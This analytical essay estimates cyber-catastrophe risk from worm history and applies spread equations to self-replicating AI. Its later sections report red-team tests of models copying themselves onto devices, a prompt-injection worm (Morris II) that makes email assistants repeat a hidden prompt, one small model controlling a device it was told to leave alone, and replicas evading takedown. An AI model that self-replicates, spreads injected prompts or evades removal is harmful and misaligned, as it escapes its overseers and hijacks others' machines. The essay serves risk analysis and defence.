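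*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) looks at events that hit several organisations at once. The researchers used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 into isolated losses and losses with a shared cause, which produced more than 150 events. Because insurance payments are capped and so understate large losses, they ranked events by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The four known catastrophes of the period all ranked in the top ten, which suggests that victim counts are a reasonable stand-in for cost.

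A power law was statistically plausible, with each tenfold increase in size making an event five to seven times less likely, which corresponds to a tail index of roughly 0.7 to 0.85. With those values in the formula above, a major worm has a 1.7% to 3.4% chance of passing $100 billion. Henderson and colleagues expect a cyber event of $100 billion to $250 billion about once every 206 years.

The estimate extends the curve to events a hundred times larger than anything in the claims data. It also comes from events unlike worms. One of the four catastrophes was CrowdStrike's faulty software update, which was not an attack. I trust the general finding that large cyber losses are heavy-tailed much more than the figure of 206 years.

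When a is below 1, the formula has no finite average, because losses grow faster than their probabilities fall. Real losses have a ceiling, since the world economy is finite, but the average then depends on where that ceiling is. At a = 0.6, the average loss per major worm is about $13 billion if damage is capped at $100 billion, and $86 billion if it is capped at $10 trillion. The difference comes from losses above $100 billion, a part of the curve that nobody has observed.

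Money is also an imperfect measure of civilizational harm. A $100 billion loss, about a tenth of a percent of the world's yearly output, would be painful but nowhere near collapse. A $10 trillion loss would be closer, but the world could still recover if society kept functioning. A power law gives the probability of a loss of a given size, but it doesn't show whether hospitals and food supplies would fail together.

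### Changing conditions and missing observers

A base rate applies to the future only if the conditions that produced it last. Malavasi and colleagues warn that estimates from historical losses reflect the past and work poorly in a constantly changing environment. For this reason, some researchers they cite prefer expert scenarios for rare, severe events.

Malware has become harder to write. In a sample that Halstead and Righetti cite, the average effort rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018. But societies have also come to depend far more on computers, so the same share of failed machines would do more harm now than in 1988. The early, harmless years are therefore fairly weak evidence about the present. The nine years since NotPetya are more relevant but much less reassuring, because Laplace's rule applied to them alone gives 9% a year, with an upper bound of 28%.

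Widely available AI that can write exploits is a larger change, and the relevant record since it arrived is close to zero years long. With no observations, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 50%, which is no reason for alarm because it reflects no information about AI.

There is another possible bias. Had a worm ended civilisation in 2004, nobody would now be compiling statistics about worms. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, analysed this effect for disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, P is the true probability of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q is the probability that humanity survives if it happens. Survivors who look back find a catastrophe with probability PQ/(1 − P + PQ), which is lower than P. The true risk exceeds the apparent one by the factor

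η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, η is 5.5, so survivors who relied on their own history would underestimate the risk more than fivefold. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit.

For malware the correction is small, because a worm could cripple organised society and still leave most people alive. If Q is 0.9 and P is 5%, η is about 1.1, which would raise an apparent 5% to about 5.5%. Even if only half of such catastrophes left anyone to keep records, the factor would be about 2. Ćirković and colleagues limit the effect to poorly understood hazards that could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, and whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Past worms could hardly have destroyed our species.

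The effect also cannot hide disasters that people survive. If worms often came close to ending civilisation, the record should contain some that cost a trillion dollars or shut down a country for months, and it contains none. Some philosophers, including Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), reject the correction entirely. Whether they are right matters little for the malware record, where changing conditions are a much more serious problem.

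### Breaking the risk into factors

The main alternative to a single base rate is to divide the risk into parts and estimate each one. Halstead and Righetti did this for data-damaging worms that people might build with AI's help. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources, from hobbyists with a few days and $1,000 to states that can put a thousand specialists and $1 billion into one operation. Each class gets two probabilities for the coming year:

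- capability, the chance that an attacker in the class could launch such a worm;
- willingness, the chance that at least one attacker in the class would do so if able.

Multiplying the two gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance that a class does not attack is 1 − p, and multiplying these terms for all five classes gives the chance that none does, ∏(1 − p). The chance of at least one attack is therefore 1 − ∏(1 − p). Adding the five probabilities instead would count years with attacks from two classes twice. Multiplying the chance of at least one attack by the damage from one attack gives the expected damage.

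Capability consists of developing an elite exploit and doing the rest of the work. The table multiplies the median estimates for a world without further progress in AI.

| Attacker class | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Professional hackers working alone | under 0.01% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Organised groups of about ten | 0.08% | 0.03% | 11% |
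| State-level teams of about 100 | 1.3% | 8.5% | 12% |
| Leading states | 2.9% | 32% | 4.7% |
| At least one attack in a year | 4% | 38% | 26% |

Superforecasters are people with strong results in past forecasting tournaments. Their total is about six times the researchers', and the experts' is about nine times. The two groups also disagree about who poses the danger. The experts attribute most of it to leading states, while the superforecasters attribute nearly as much to criminal and similar groups as to mid-level states. The historical rate of 13% is between the totals. Halstead and Righetti ran simulations over ranges of estimates instead of multiplying medians, but they report the same disagreements about state willingness and the abilities of mid-level attackers.

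Unlike a single base rate, a model like this can show what people disagree about, but it still relies on base rates. Part of the case for low willingness among leading states is that none launched a broadly destructive worm between 1998 and 2023, though they probably could have. Halstead and Righetti infer from this a risk of at most 4% a year. But 4% is one divided by 26 years, which is a reasonable central guess. The 95% upper bound for zero events in 26 years is 11%.

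The model also assumes that everyone in a class is equally capable. An 8% capability estimate for lone professionals therefore means an 8% chance that all 10,000 to 100,000 of them are capable. If it meant that 8% of them were capable, there would be at least 800 capable people and the risk would be much higher. The researchers say in hindsight that estimating the number of attackers separately might have been better. The formula treats the classes as independent, although the 2017 leak armed North Korea and Russia at the same time.

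The survey behind these estimates was small. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first wave in July and August 2025, though two of the experts completed only part of it. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered the second wave in December 2025 and January 2026. The expert column above therefore summarises the answers of four people, whom the researchers had chosen partly because they were easy to reach. Respondents read a 16-page summary of the research and could not discuss their answers with one another.

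Discussion might not have brought them closer to agreement. Nine experts gave estimates for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), another factor-by-factor project, then discussed their differences and estimated again. Their answers still varied widely on quantities such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year and the harm per attack.

Halstead and Righetti then asked how the risk would change if AI enabled a quarter of lone professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. They asked respondents to assume that anyone could download the model and that it had no safeguards. The median expert's probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 rose about 3.5-fold, to 41%, and the median superforecaster's tripled, to 15%. Expected damage from all data-damaging worms that year rose from about $15 billion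 to $67 billion for the median expert and from $10 billion to $33 billion for the median superforecaster. Both increases are within the two- to fivefold range that the study reports overall. In the factor model, the extra damage from the first such worm was roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

Halstead and Righetti consider the starting figures of $10 billion and $15 billion implausible because they are about ten times the historical average, which is not a strong objection if losses are heavy-tailed. The median respondent in each group gave about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion in 2026, even without further AI progress. That chance alone adds between $1 billion and $10 billion to the expected damage, and seventeen years without such a worm cannot show that 0.1% is too high. The relative increase is probably more trustworthy than either total, since respondents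 compared two versions of the same year.

All the answers predate Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April 2026. At the time of the survey, models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working exploits. The median respondents expected AI to give lone hackers this ability around 2030, which Halstead and Righetti now consider too late. They find it hard to rule out that a freely downloadable model at Mythos's level, without safeguards, would already be enough. The increase in risk they describe may therefore come earlier than the respondents expected, but its size is as uncertain as before.

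The model also concerns people who misuse AI. Its willingness figures come from the motives of hackers and states, which are poor guides to whether an AI system would copy itself without instructions. A similar model for self-replicating AI would need three estimates that the survey did not collect: the chance that a system starts copying itself, how fast copies spread compared with how fast they are removed, and how much harm the surviving copies do.

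## How fast copies spread, and what each copy must carry

Security researchers use an equation from epidemiology to study the balance between the spread and removal of worms. The same equation works for AI systems, but with very different numbers.

### The growth equation

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

- I is the number of infected machines, and dI/dt is how fast that number changes.
- N is the number of machines the program could infect.
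- b is the spread rate, the number of new machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time while nearly all targets are still clean.
- g is the removal rate, the share of infected machines that people clean or disconnect per unit of time.

The term (1 − I/N) is the share of targets that are still clean. It starts close to 1, so the infected population at first grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/(b − g) units of time (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). As more attempts hit machines that already have the program, growth slows, and the infected population levels off at N(1 − g/b). If g is at least as large as b, the outbreak dies out, however large N is.

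If infected machines are cleaned at a rate g, the average machine stays infected for 1/g. An outbreak keeps growing only if the average infected machine infects more than one other in that time.

N, the number of machines a program can infect, depends on what the program needs. A worm that uses a flaw in one product can infect only machines that run an unpatched version of that product. An AI system also needs a way into each machine, and if it carries its own model, the machine must have enough memory and processing power to run that model.

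The spread rate b depends on how long each new infection takes, from the search for a target to the start of the new copy. Many worms simply try internet addresses at random. There are about 4.3 billion addresses in the older numbering system, IPv4, so a worm that tries s addresses per second has a spread rate of

b = sN / 4.3 billion.

For such a worm, a larger N means both faster spread and a larger outbreak. An AI system that needs hours to install each copy would spend little of its time searching, so its spread rate would depend mostly on how long installation takes.

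For simplicity, the equation assumes that any infected machine can reach any other and that a cleaned machine can catch the program again. Patching breaks the second assumption because it lowers N.

### How fast Code Red and Slammer spread

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute. David Moore, Colleen Shannon and k claffy measured the outbreak in *Code-Red: a case study on the spread and victims of an Internet worm* (2002) by monitoring a large block of internet addresses with almost no computers behind them. Such addresses receive little legitimate traffic, so the researchers could identify and count infected machines when the worm, trying addresses at random, contacted them.

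An earlier version of Code Red used the same flaw but spread poorly. Its random number generator started from the same value in every copy, so all the copies tried the same addresses in the same order. The 19 July version fixed this. Both versions had the same N, and the difference in b decided whether the worm became a major outbreak.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore et al., 2003) reports that the number of machines infected with SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minutes, compared with about every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer was only 376 bytes long, about as much data as three sentences of English. It fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data, and the receiving machine did not have to reply. Code Red was about ten times as long and had to open a connection and wait for an answer at each address. A machine infected with Slammer could therefore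 send out copies as fast as its internet link allowed, which was about 4,000 a second on average early in the outbreak.

These measurements fit the equation fairly well. With 4,000 tries a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, b is about 0.07 per second, which gives a doubling time of ten seconds. For Code Red, the equation gives a peak of about 1,700 new infections a minute, somewhat below the measured figure.

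### Sixteen doublings

Growing from one copy to 75,000, roughly the number of machines Slammer infected, takes about 16.2 doublings. The table shows how long that takes at three speeds, if growth never slows and nobody removes any copies. The three-day doubling time for replicating AI is illustrative. The last column shows how soon, on average, copies would have to be removed for an outbreak spreading at that speed to stop growing.

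| | Doubling time | Time to 75,000 copies | Spread stops if the average infection lasts less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Code Red | 37 minutes | 10 hours | 53 minutes |
| Replicating AI (illustrative) | 3 days | 49 days | 4.3 days |

Slammer took about ten minutes to infect 90% of vulnerable machines. The shortage of uninfected machines explains only a little of the delay, because the full equation, which accounts for that shortage, still predicts 90% at 2.7 minutes. Most of the delay came from congestion. After about three minutes the copies were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and parts of the internet had no capacity left to carry the traffic.

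If a population doubles every three days without any removal, b is 0.69/3, or 0.23 per day, so each machine infects another every 4.3 days on average. If defenders clean machines in less time than that, on average, the number of copies shrinks. Nobody could have cleaned machines within the 12 seconds needed to stop Slammer, but a company's security team might well clean them within four days.

Owners of home devices, by contrast, may not notice an infection for months. If the average infection lasted ten days, the AI population would still double every 5.3 days and would level off at 57% of the machines it could infect. If no copies were removed, it would reach two million machines, the size of the Kimwolf botnet, in about 63 days.

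### Three ways for an AI system to travel

How long a copy takes depends on what has to move, and an AI system does not always have to move its whole model.

| Way of travelling | Size | Speed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying the weights | Under 1 GB to more than 100 GB | Probably hours to days per copy | Large transfers, and machines that can run the model |
| Borrowing inference from a captured machine | Agent software on weak machines, full weights only on those with a suitable GPU | About 20 machines in a week in one laboratory test | Copies on weak machines stop working without a captured GPU |
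| Moving only text | One email, or about 50 KB of files | Seconds to transfer, with no measured doubling time | The company that runs the model can cut it off |

A copy that **carries the weights** can keep running when every other copy is gone, but the weights are large and slow to send. The file in Palisade's tests was 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending it would take 26 hours over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second, or under three hours at 100 megabits.

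Smaller models take less time to copy. A common way to shrink a model is to store each of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) in four bits instead of sixteen, which reduces a model with 26 billion parameters to about 13 gigabytes. Copying that file at 10 megabits a second would take about three hours. The target machine could instead download the model from a public site. The infected machine would then not have to upload it, but the site's operator would have a chance to block the download.

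*Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026), a study that bred small language models over many generations, concludes that current models are so large that covert spread would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this. That is probably right for a 100-gigabyte model on a monitored company network. It is less clear for a model of a few gigabytes on a home network, where people stream films of that size every evening.

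Borrowing inference gets around the shortage of capable machines, and it let the Toronto prototype reach machines too weak to run its model. Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines on which they had planted common weaknesses. It copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines per run, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 1.6 days over the week. Early growth may have been faster, because a network of 33 machines soon runs out of uninfected machines. Growth would probably be slower on the real internet, where most machines would not have a planted weakness.

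Guan and colleagues point out that removing any single machine would not stop such a worm, because its reasoning capacity is spread over several infected hosts. But the copies on weak machines depend on those hosts, so if defenders clean the captured GPUs first, the remaining copies can't choose their next step until they reach another GPU. GPUs are also expensive, so their owners have a reason to check whether somebody else is using them.

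**Moving only text** is by far the fastest way for a copy to spread. The best-known demonstration is Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes it as a prompt that spreads between AI email assistants without any action by their users. When an assistant searches stored messages for useful context, it picks up the hidden prompt, which makes the model repeat the prompt in what it writes next. The worm doesn't need to carry a model because each company's own model runs the prompt. The paper also describes a proposed defence that labels text from other AI systems so that an assistant does not treat it as an instruction.

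An AI agent can spread without carrying its language model. OpenClaw is an open-source framework for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, hold each agent's personality and goals and distinguish it from other OpenClaw agents. The framework is free to download, and the reasoning comes from a language model that usually runs on a company's servers. An agent could therefore copy its files to a rented server and start a second instance there. Some writers on AI safety call agents that spread like this "personality self-replicators".

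Agents that rely on a company's model fall outside Pan and colleagues' definition of replicating AI, because the company can switch that model off. This dependence is their main weakness. An agent could change providers. It could also switch to an open-weight model on its own hardware, but then somebody would have to supply that hardware, and the model's size would be a problem again.

### Anthropic's tests on cheap devices

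Until October 2026, most of the debate about AI systems that carry their own weights was about machines with powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They tested different parts of the problem in separate experiments.

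In one experiment, a small model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of unfamiliar hardware. Models also did better when earlier copies had left them notes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The growth equation treats b as constant, but if setup were the only step that could fail, this rise would nearly double b and cut a doubling time of three days to about 1.6 days.

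Another experiment used 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each and had 4 gigabytes of memory apiece. Google's Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters was too large for any single box, so the researchers, not the model, divided it among all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly 18 English words a minute. That is about 34,000 tokens a day, which an agent can easily use on one task if several attempts fail. Slow inference could therefore delay each copy more than the file transfer would. Boxes in 15 different homes would probably run the model even more slowly, because they would have to exchange intermediate results over the internet.

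The experiment closest to a worm took place behind a firewall, on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers placed the program on one machine and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. Spreading from one machine to eight also takes only three doublings, while an outbreak the size of Slammer's takes sixteen.

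This test left out two of the hardest parts of the problem. The target machines had an open port that required no login, so the model did not have to break in, which is why Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the imitation devices were also too small to run GLM-5.2, the model that directed the copying, so it ran on a separate server. The program it spread to the devices depended on the model running there.

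Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of a replicator on such devices to double over a period of days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports their estimate that each copy would take a day or more. Even a network as large as Kimwolf would have only about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would fill about five data-centre servers. Two million boxes, divided into groups of 15, could run about 130,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but each would be as slow as the one in the test and unable to respond quickly to anything.

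Internet providers might also notice the spread, because TV boxes in different homes do not normally send each other large files. Stanciuc adds that providers could then quarantine the infected customers.

Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could already do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when doing them all in sequence. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, one should match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026. Zhou and Freeman call this date a rough estimate and think small replicators may be possible soon after. To replicate, a small model would also have to break into real devices and run on them fast enough to be useful.

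By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a test in which a model of that size completed the cycle on household devices. Small models had completed it on more powerful computers before the forecast. In Palisade's tests in May, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33% of attempts, according to the news report *ai can hack computers and clone itself researchers watched*. The Toronto worm also used a small model, and Guan and colleagues credit much of its success to the surrounding software, which gave the model technical information it lacked. Better software of this kind could therefore make small replicators possible before small models reach the level of GLM-5.2.

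### What outside experts made of the study

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusion, arguing that the experiment involved no self-replication, hacking or agency. He wrote that it "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what the headline promised. Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread and that the targets required no login.

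The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register raised similar objections, according to The Dispute Index. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

Kurtzer is right that nothing in the study replicated independently. The researchers showed that a large model can direct the copying and that cheap devices can run a smaller model slowly, but they did not show one model doing both. They acknowledge that they do not yet have "a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objection about hacking is weaker. Cheap Android TV boxes have often shipped with this kind of open port, and Brian Krebs has reported that Kimwolf spread through it, so for those devices the test was less artificial than it sounds. As in Palisade's tests, the explicit instructions mean only that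 the study measured ability and not inclination.

The remaining hardware problem is that a model small enough to run quickly on a small computer may be unreliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the technology writer Adrian Saxton (2026) describes running a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on a single-board computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The file was only 768 megabytes, and the model wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than thirty times as fast as the 26-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's boxes. But after Saxton listed three devices it was allowed to control and told it to refuse requests for any others, it tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list.

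Saxton thinks a version with 4 billion parameters would probably have passed that check, but it needed about 3.6 gigabytes of memory and the board had only 3 free. Six prompts on one board are weak evidence, but they do show the trade-off that a replicator on cheap devices would face. A model that fits on one device makes mistakes on simple tasks, and a more capable model has to run across several devices, which makes it slow.

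### Where speed and hosts mislead the comparison

A replicating AI that carries its own weights would spread much more slowly than Slammer did. A doubling time of three days is about 30,000 times as long as Slammer's and more than 100 times as long as Code Red's. Defenders had minutes or hours to respond to those worms, but they would have weeks to study an AI outbreak, warn device owners and block its traffic. In this respect, the history of worms makes replicating AI look more dangerous than it is. However, an AI system that copies only text, not its weights, could spread as fast as the email worms did, although the companies that run the models could intervene centrally.

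Slow spread helps the attacker in one way, by making the early copies harder to notice. Slammer clogged networks within minutes, so people noticed it right away, whereas a population of copies that doubles every few days could reach thousands of machines before anybody looked for it. The weeks of warning help defenders only if someone notices the early copies.

By contrast, a sceptic who uses the size of past outbreaks to estimate N, the number of machines at risk, is likely to set it too low. Slammer could attack only one product. An AI system that can work out how to install itself on unfamiliar hardware has no such fixed limit. The Toronto worm, for example, spread across Linux, Windows and household devices by choosing a different way into each. Slow growth offers little protection against a larger N, because reaching ten times as many machines takes only 3.3 more doublings, or about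 ten days if each doubling takes three days.

For now, the need for memory and processing power offsets much of this advantage, because the models that manage the whole cycle do not fit on the cheapest devices. That limit is likely to weaken as small models improve. The number of machines open to an ordinary worm usually falls after its release, as owners install the patch, but the number that can run a capable AI copy would grow with each improvement in small models, even if nobody discovered new flaws.

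## How outbreaks end

Defenders can shrink an outbreak by cleaning infected machines, protecting those that are still vulnerable, or cutting the malware off from whoever controls it. Most large outbreaks ended through a mix of these methods, and defenders rarely cleaned every infected machine.

### Blocking the spread

A patch protects a machine only if the owner installs it before the worm arrives. When Conficker appeared in November 2008, Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw it used. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that a third of all machines still lacked that patch in January 2009. Owners were much quicker in March 2021, when hackers were breaking into Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Halstead and Righetti found that 80% of those servers had the patch after ten days and more than 92% after 23 days. They think this was probably faster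 than usual, because the attacks were already under way.

Filtering blocks a worm's traffic on the network without repairing the infected machines. SQL Slammer reached its targets through a single port, 1434, which most networks did not need to leave open to the internet. Network operators began dropping traffic to that port within hours, and the flood subsided even where nobody had yet repaired the infected servers. If the worm had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port would have blocked the web as well.

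WannaCry slowed down because of a feature in its own code. Before encrypting anything, each copy tried to open a web page at a meaningless address. If the page loaded, the copy did not encrypt the files. Seven hours into the outbreak, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for a small fee. Infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours, so two more hours at that pace would have taken the total from 230,000 to more than 700,000. Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, estimated that registering the address prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections.

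Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it included the kill switch. The switch didn't protect some machines, because firewalls stopped them from reaching the web address it relied on. The outbreak's modest size was therefore partly luck, which also affects any base rate that includes WannaCry.

### Cutting off the operators

A botnet needs a channel for receiving instructions, and defenders can sometimes take over that channel. Every day, each machine infected with Conficker calculated a list of 250 web addresses and tried to contact them. The criminals had to register only one of these addresses to send new instructions, but defenders had to register or block all of them.

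Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and the organisations that manage web addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to do this. They worked out how the malware generated its list of addresses, then directed those addresses to their own servers, called sinkholes. A sinkhole records every infected machine that contacts it and sends back no orders.

In March 2009, the group made two small mistakes that let the criminals reach part of the botnet and install a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day and could pass updates directly between infected machines. The criminals still eventually abandoned the botnet.

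Police can also seize the servers that control a botnet. They did this in January 2021 to Emotet, which spread by email and whose operators installed other criminals' malware for a fee. Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers over the previous nine months, according to the US Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own, which infected computers then downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the link to the criminals but did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed. In April the police triggered an uninstall process on roughly one million computers, according to SecurityWeek (2021).

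Emotet returned on 15 November 2021. According to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021), another botnet, TrickBot, was installing it on machines that TrickBot already controlled. Emotet had once spread TrickBot in the same way. A group of companies had taken down 94% of TrickBot's most important servers in October 2020, but Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021) found that TrickBot was the most common malware family in May, June and September 2021. In both cases, the people, code and business contacts had survived the loss of the servers.

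The new Emotet botnet was small at first, so the takedown did set the criminals back. It bought almost ten months.

### What stays infected

Stopping an outbreak from growing is much easier than eradicating it. The best evidence is from Conficker, because the sinkhole still recorded connections from infected machines after the worm's operators had given up. Asghari and colleagues analysed the sinkhole's records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. They counted internet addresses hour by hour to limit double counting.

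In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, which halved it in about a year and a half. The annual decline was about 23% in the slowest countries and more than 50% in the fastest. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. In many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the share of computers running the vulnerable versions of Windows, so owners of infected machines were apparently slower than other people to replace their computers.

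Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that helped internet providers warn infected customers. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that these centres sped up the cleanup. Because so few countries had them, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it would probably have detected a large one.

The providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. That would have been a mistake, because 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more recent and more serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. Two North American providers that warned their customers said that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were soon reinfected.

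The state of the machines beforehand did make a difference. Countries with high rates of software piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates, after allowing for their general level of computer development. Users of pirated Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy.

Arresting a botnet's creators doesn't clean the infected machines or stop others from reusing the code. Mirai's creators published its code in 2016, and three men pleaded guilty in the United States the following year. Other criminals have built on the code ever since. One descendant, Aisuru, appeared in late 2024, and attackers used it in October 2025 to start another botnet, Kimwolf. On 2 January 2026, a security company publicly disclosed the flaw that had let Kimwolf grow rapidly, but the disclosure slowed Kimwolf only somewhat, according to KrebsOnSecurity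 (2026).

In March, American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted both botnets and two smaller ones. SecurityWeek's *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (2026) reports that the four had compromised more than three million devices. Two months later, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man on suspicion of running Kimwolf, as KrebsOnSecurity reported. Securing the devices is a separate problem. Restarting a camera clears Mirai from its memory, but if the factory password still works, Mirai soon infects it again.

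### Why large worms became rare after 2005

Rohlf lists more causes for the decline than Halstead and Righetti do, but gives no data for any of them. The evidence is good for some causes and limited for others.

**Default updates** are the best-supported explanation. In 2004 Microsoft turned on automatic updates by default in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date machines rose from 5% to 90%. The same update turned on a firewall that blocked most unrequested connections, so the two effects are hard to separate. Together they fit the timing well and explain why worms like Slammer, which needed no action from the user, became harder to write.

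**Email filtering** is the most likely reason for the decline of email worms, which made up most worms before 2005. Patching could not have stopped people from opening attachments. Microsoft introduced a new filter in 2003 and said a year later that it caught more than 90% of spam. The timing again fits the decline, but the 90% figure is Microsoft's own and measures spam rather than worms.

**Memory protections** came too late to have started the decline. Rohlf's example is address space layout randomisation, which loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that an exploit can't rely on finding them. Windows first had it in Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. The technique may have helped keep worms rare afterwards. Microsoft knew of no Windows 10 machine that caught WannaCry, but Windows 10 had several new protections and also updated itself, so this can't be attributed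 to any one of them.

**More varied systems** are the weakest explanation. The internet is less uniform than it was, as Rohlf says, with far more phones and many kinds of server. But in 2017 about 400 million computers still ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could infect if unpatched. There were about that many internet users in 2000.

**The value of exploits** probably explains much of the quiet between 2009 and 2017. A spy agency can use a good exploit in secret for years, but a worm reveals the flaw to everyone within hours. The 2017 leak of the US National Security Agency's tools was a natural experiment. It made an elite exploit freely available, and two groups that had not developed it soon used it in WannaCry and NotPetya. This is only one leak, but it supports Halstead and Righetti's view that a shortage of such exploits limits worms.

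Some of these causes will last better than others. Automatic updates and email filters would still work if AI made exploits easy to develop, but attackers would have little reason to save an exploit for a quieter attack. Most of the improvements also came after defenders had learned from years of outbreaks that did limited damage, and Microsoft made several of them explicitly in response to those outbreaks.

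### Which methods would work on replicating AI

The answer depends on whether an AI system carries its own weights or relies on a model that a company runs.

| Method | AI that carries its weights | AI that relies on a company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Closes one way in, and slow spread leaves time for it | The same, if it spreads by breaking in |
| Filtering | Large transfers stand out on monitored networks | A few kilobytes of text are hard to spot |
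| Taking over a reporting address | Useless if copies work independently | The company can close the accounts |
| Kill switch | Only if a developer built one in and nobody removed it | The company can refuse to run the model |
| Seizing servers | Removes only the copies on those servers | Removes those copies, while the model stays available elsewhere |

Patching should work better against slow AI than it did against fast worms. Suppose an AI population doubles every three days through a single flaw, and owners start installing the patch as the outbreak begins. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of widely used software now install a patch within two weeks to three months. If owners patch at a steady rate and nobody cleans a single infected machine, the population grows by a factor of

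exp(b/k),

where b is the spread rate, 0.23 per day, and k is the rate at which owners patch. If 90% of them patch within 15 days, k is 0.15 per day and the population grows about 4.5-fold before it runs out of targets. If they take 90 days, k is 0.026 and it grows about 8,000-fold. A worm like Slammer would have infected everything within minutes in both cases. This protection is lost if the AI can find another flaw as the old one closes.

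Modern security software looks for unusual behaviour as well as known malicious code, so a company would have a fair chance of noticing an AI system's heavy computing and large file transfers. Worms were less noticeable once they had finished spreading. Conficker, for example, put so little load on a computer that people could ignore it for years.

A self-replicating AI's main advantage is that it may have no central infrastructure for defenders to seize. The later version of Conficker already had this advantage in part, because it could update itself from one machine to another. WannaCry's copies kept contacting Hutchins's address because they were programmed to, but an AI system could detect that a countermeasure had blocked one route and try another. Arrests would not help either if no person were in charge, since, as Rohlf writes, "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector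 of numbers."

Rohlf suggests that developers could build weaknesses into models on purpose, so that other computers could recognise a copy or limit what it does. All copies of a model would share the weakness, which would make it a deliberate version of WannaCry's switch. He admits that bad actors could remove the weakness from an open-weight model. It might still work on a copy that had escaped from a careful developer.

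An AI system would be hardest to remove from badly maintained devices. To stop a population that doubles every three days, defenders would have to clean each infected machine within about four days on average. Conficker's rate of decline implies that its average infection lasted about two years, assuming almost no machines were reinfected. People would presumably act faster against a dangerous AI than against a defunct botnet, but even removing it ten times as fast would be far too slow.

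The history of takedowns makes replicating AI look easier to eradicate than it would be, because the best-known successes relied on the worm or botnet having a fixed address or a central server. It also understates the value of patching, which could stop a slow outbreak early.

### Defenders with AI

AI that can find software flaws helps both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser fixing 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found. An attacker with a similar model can no longer use those flaws against an updated browser.

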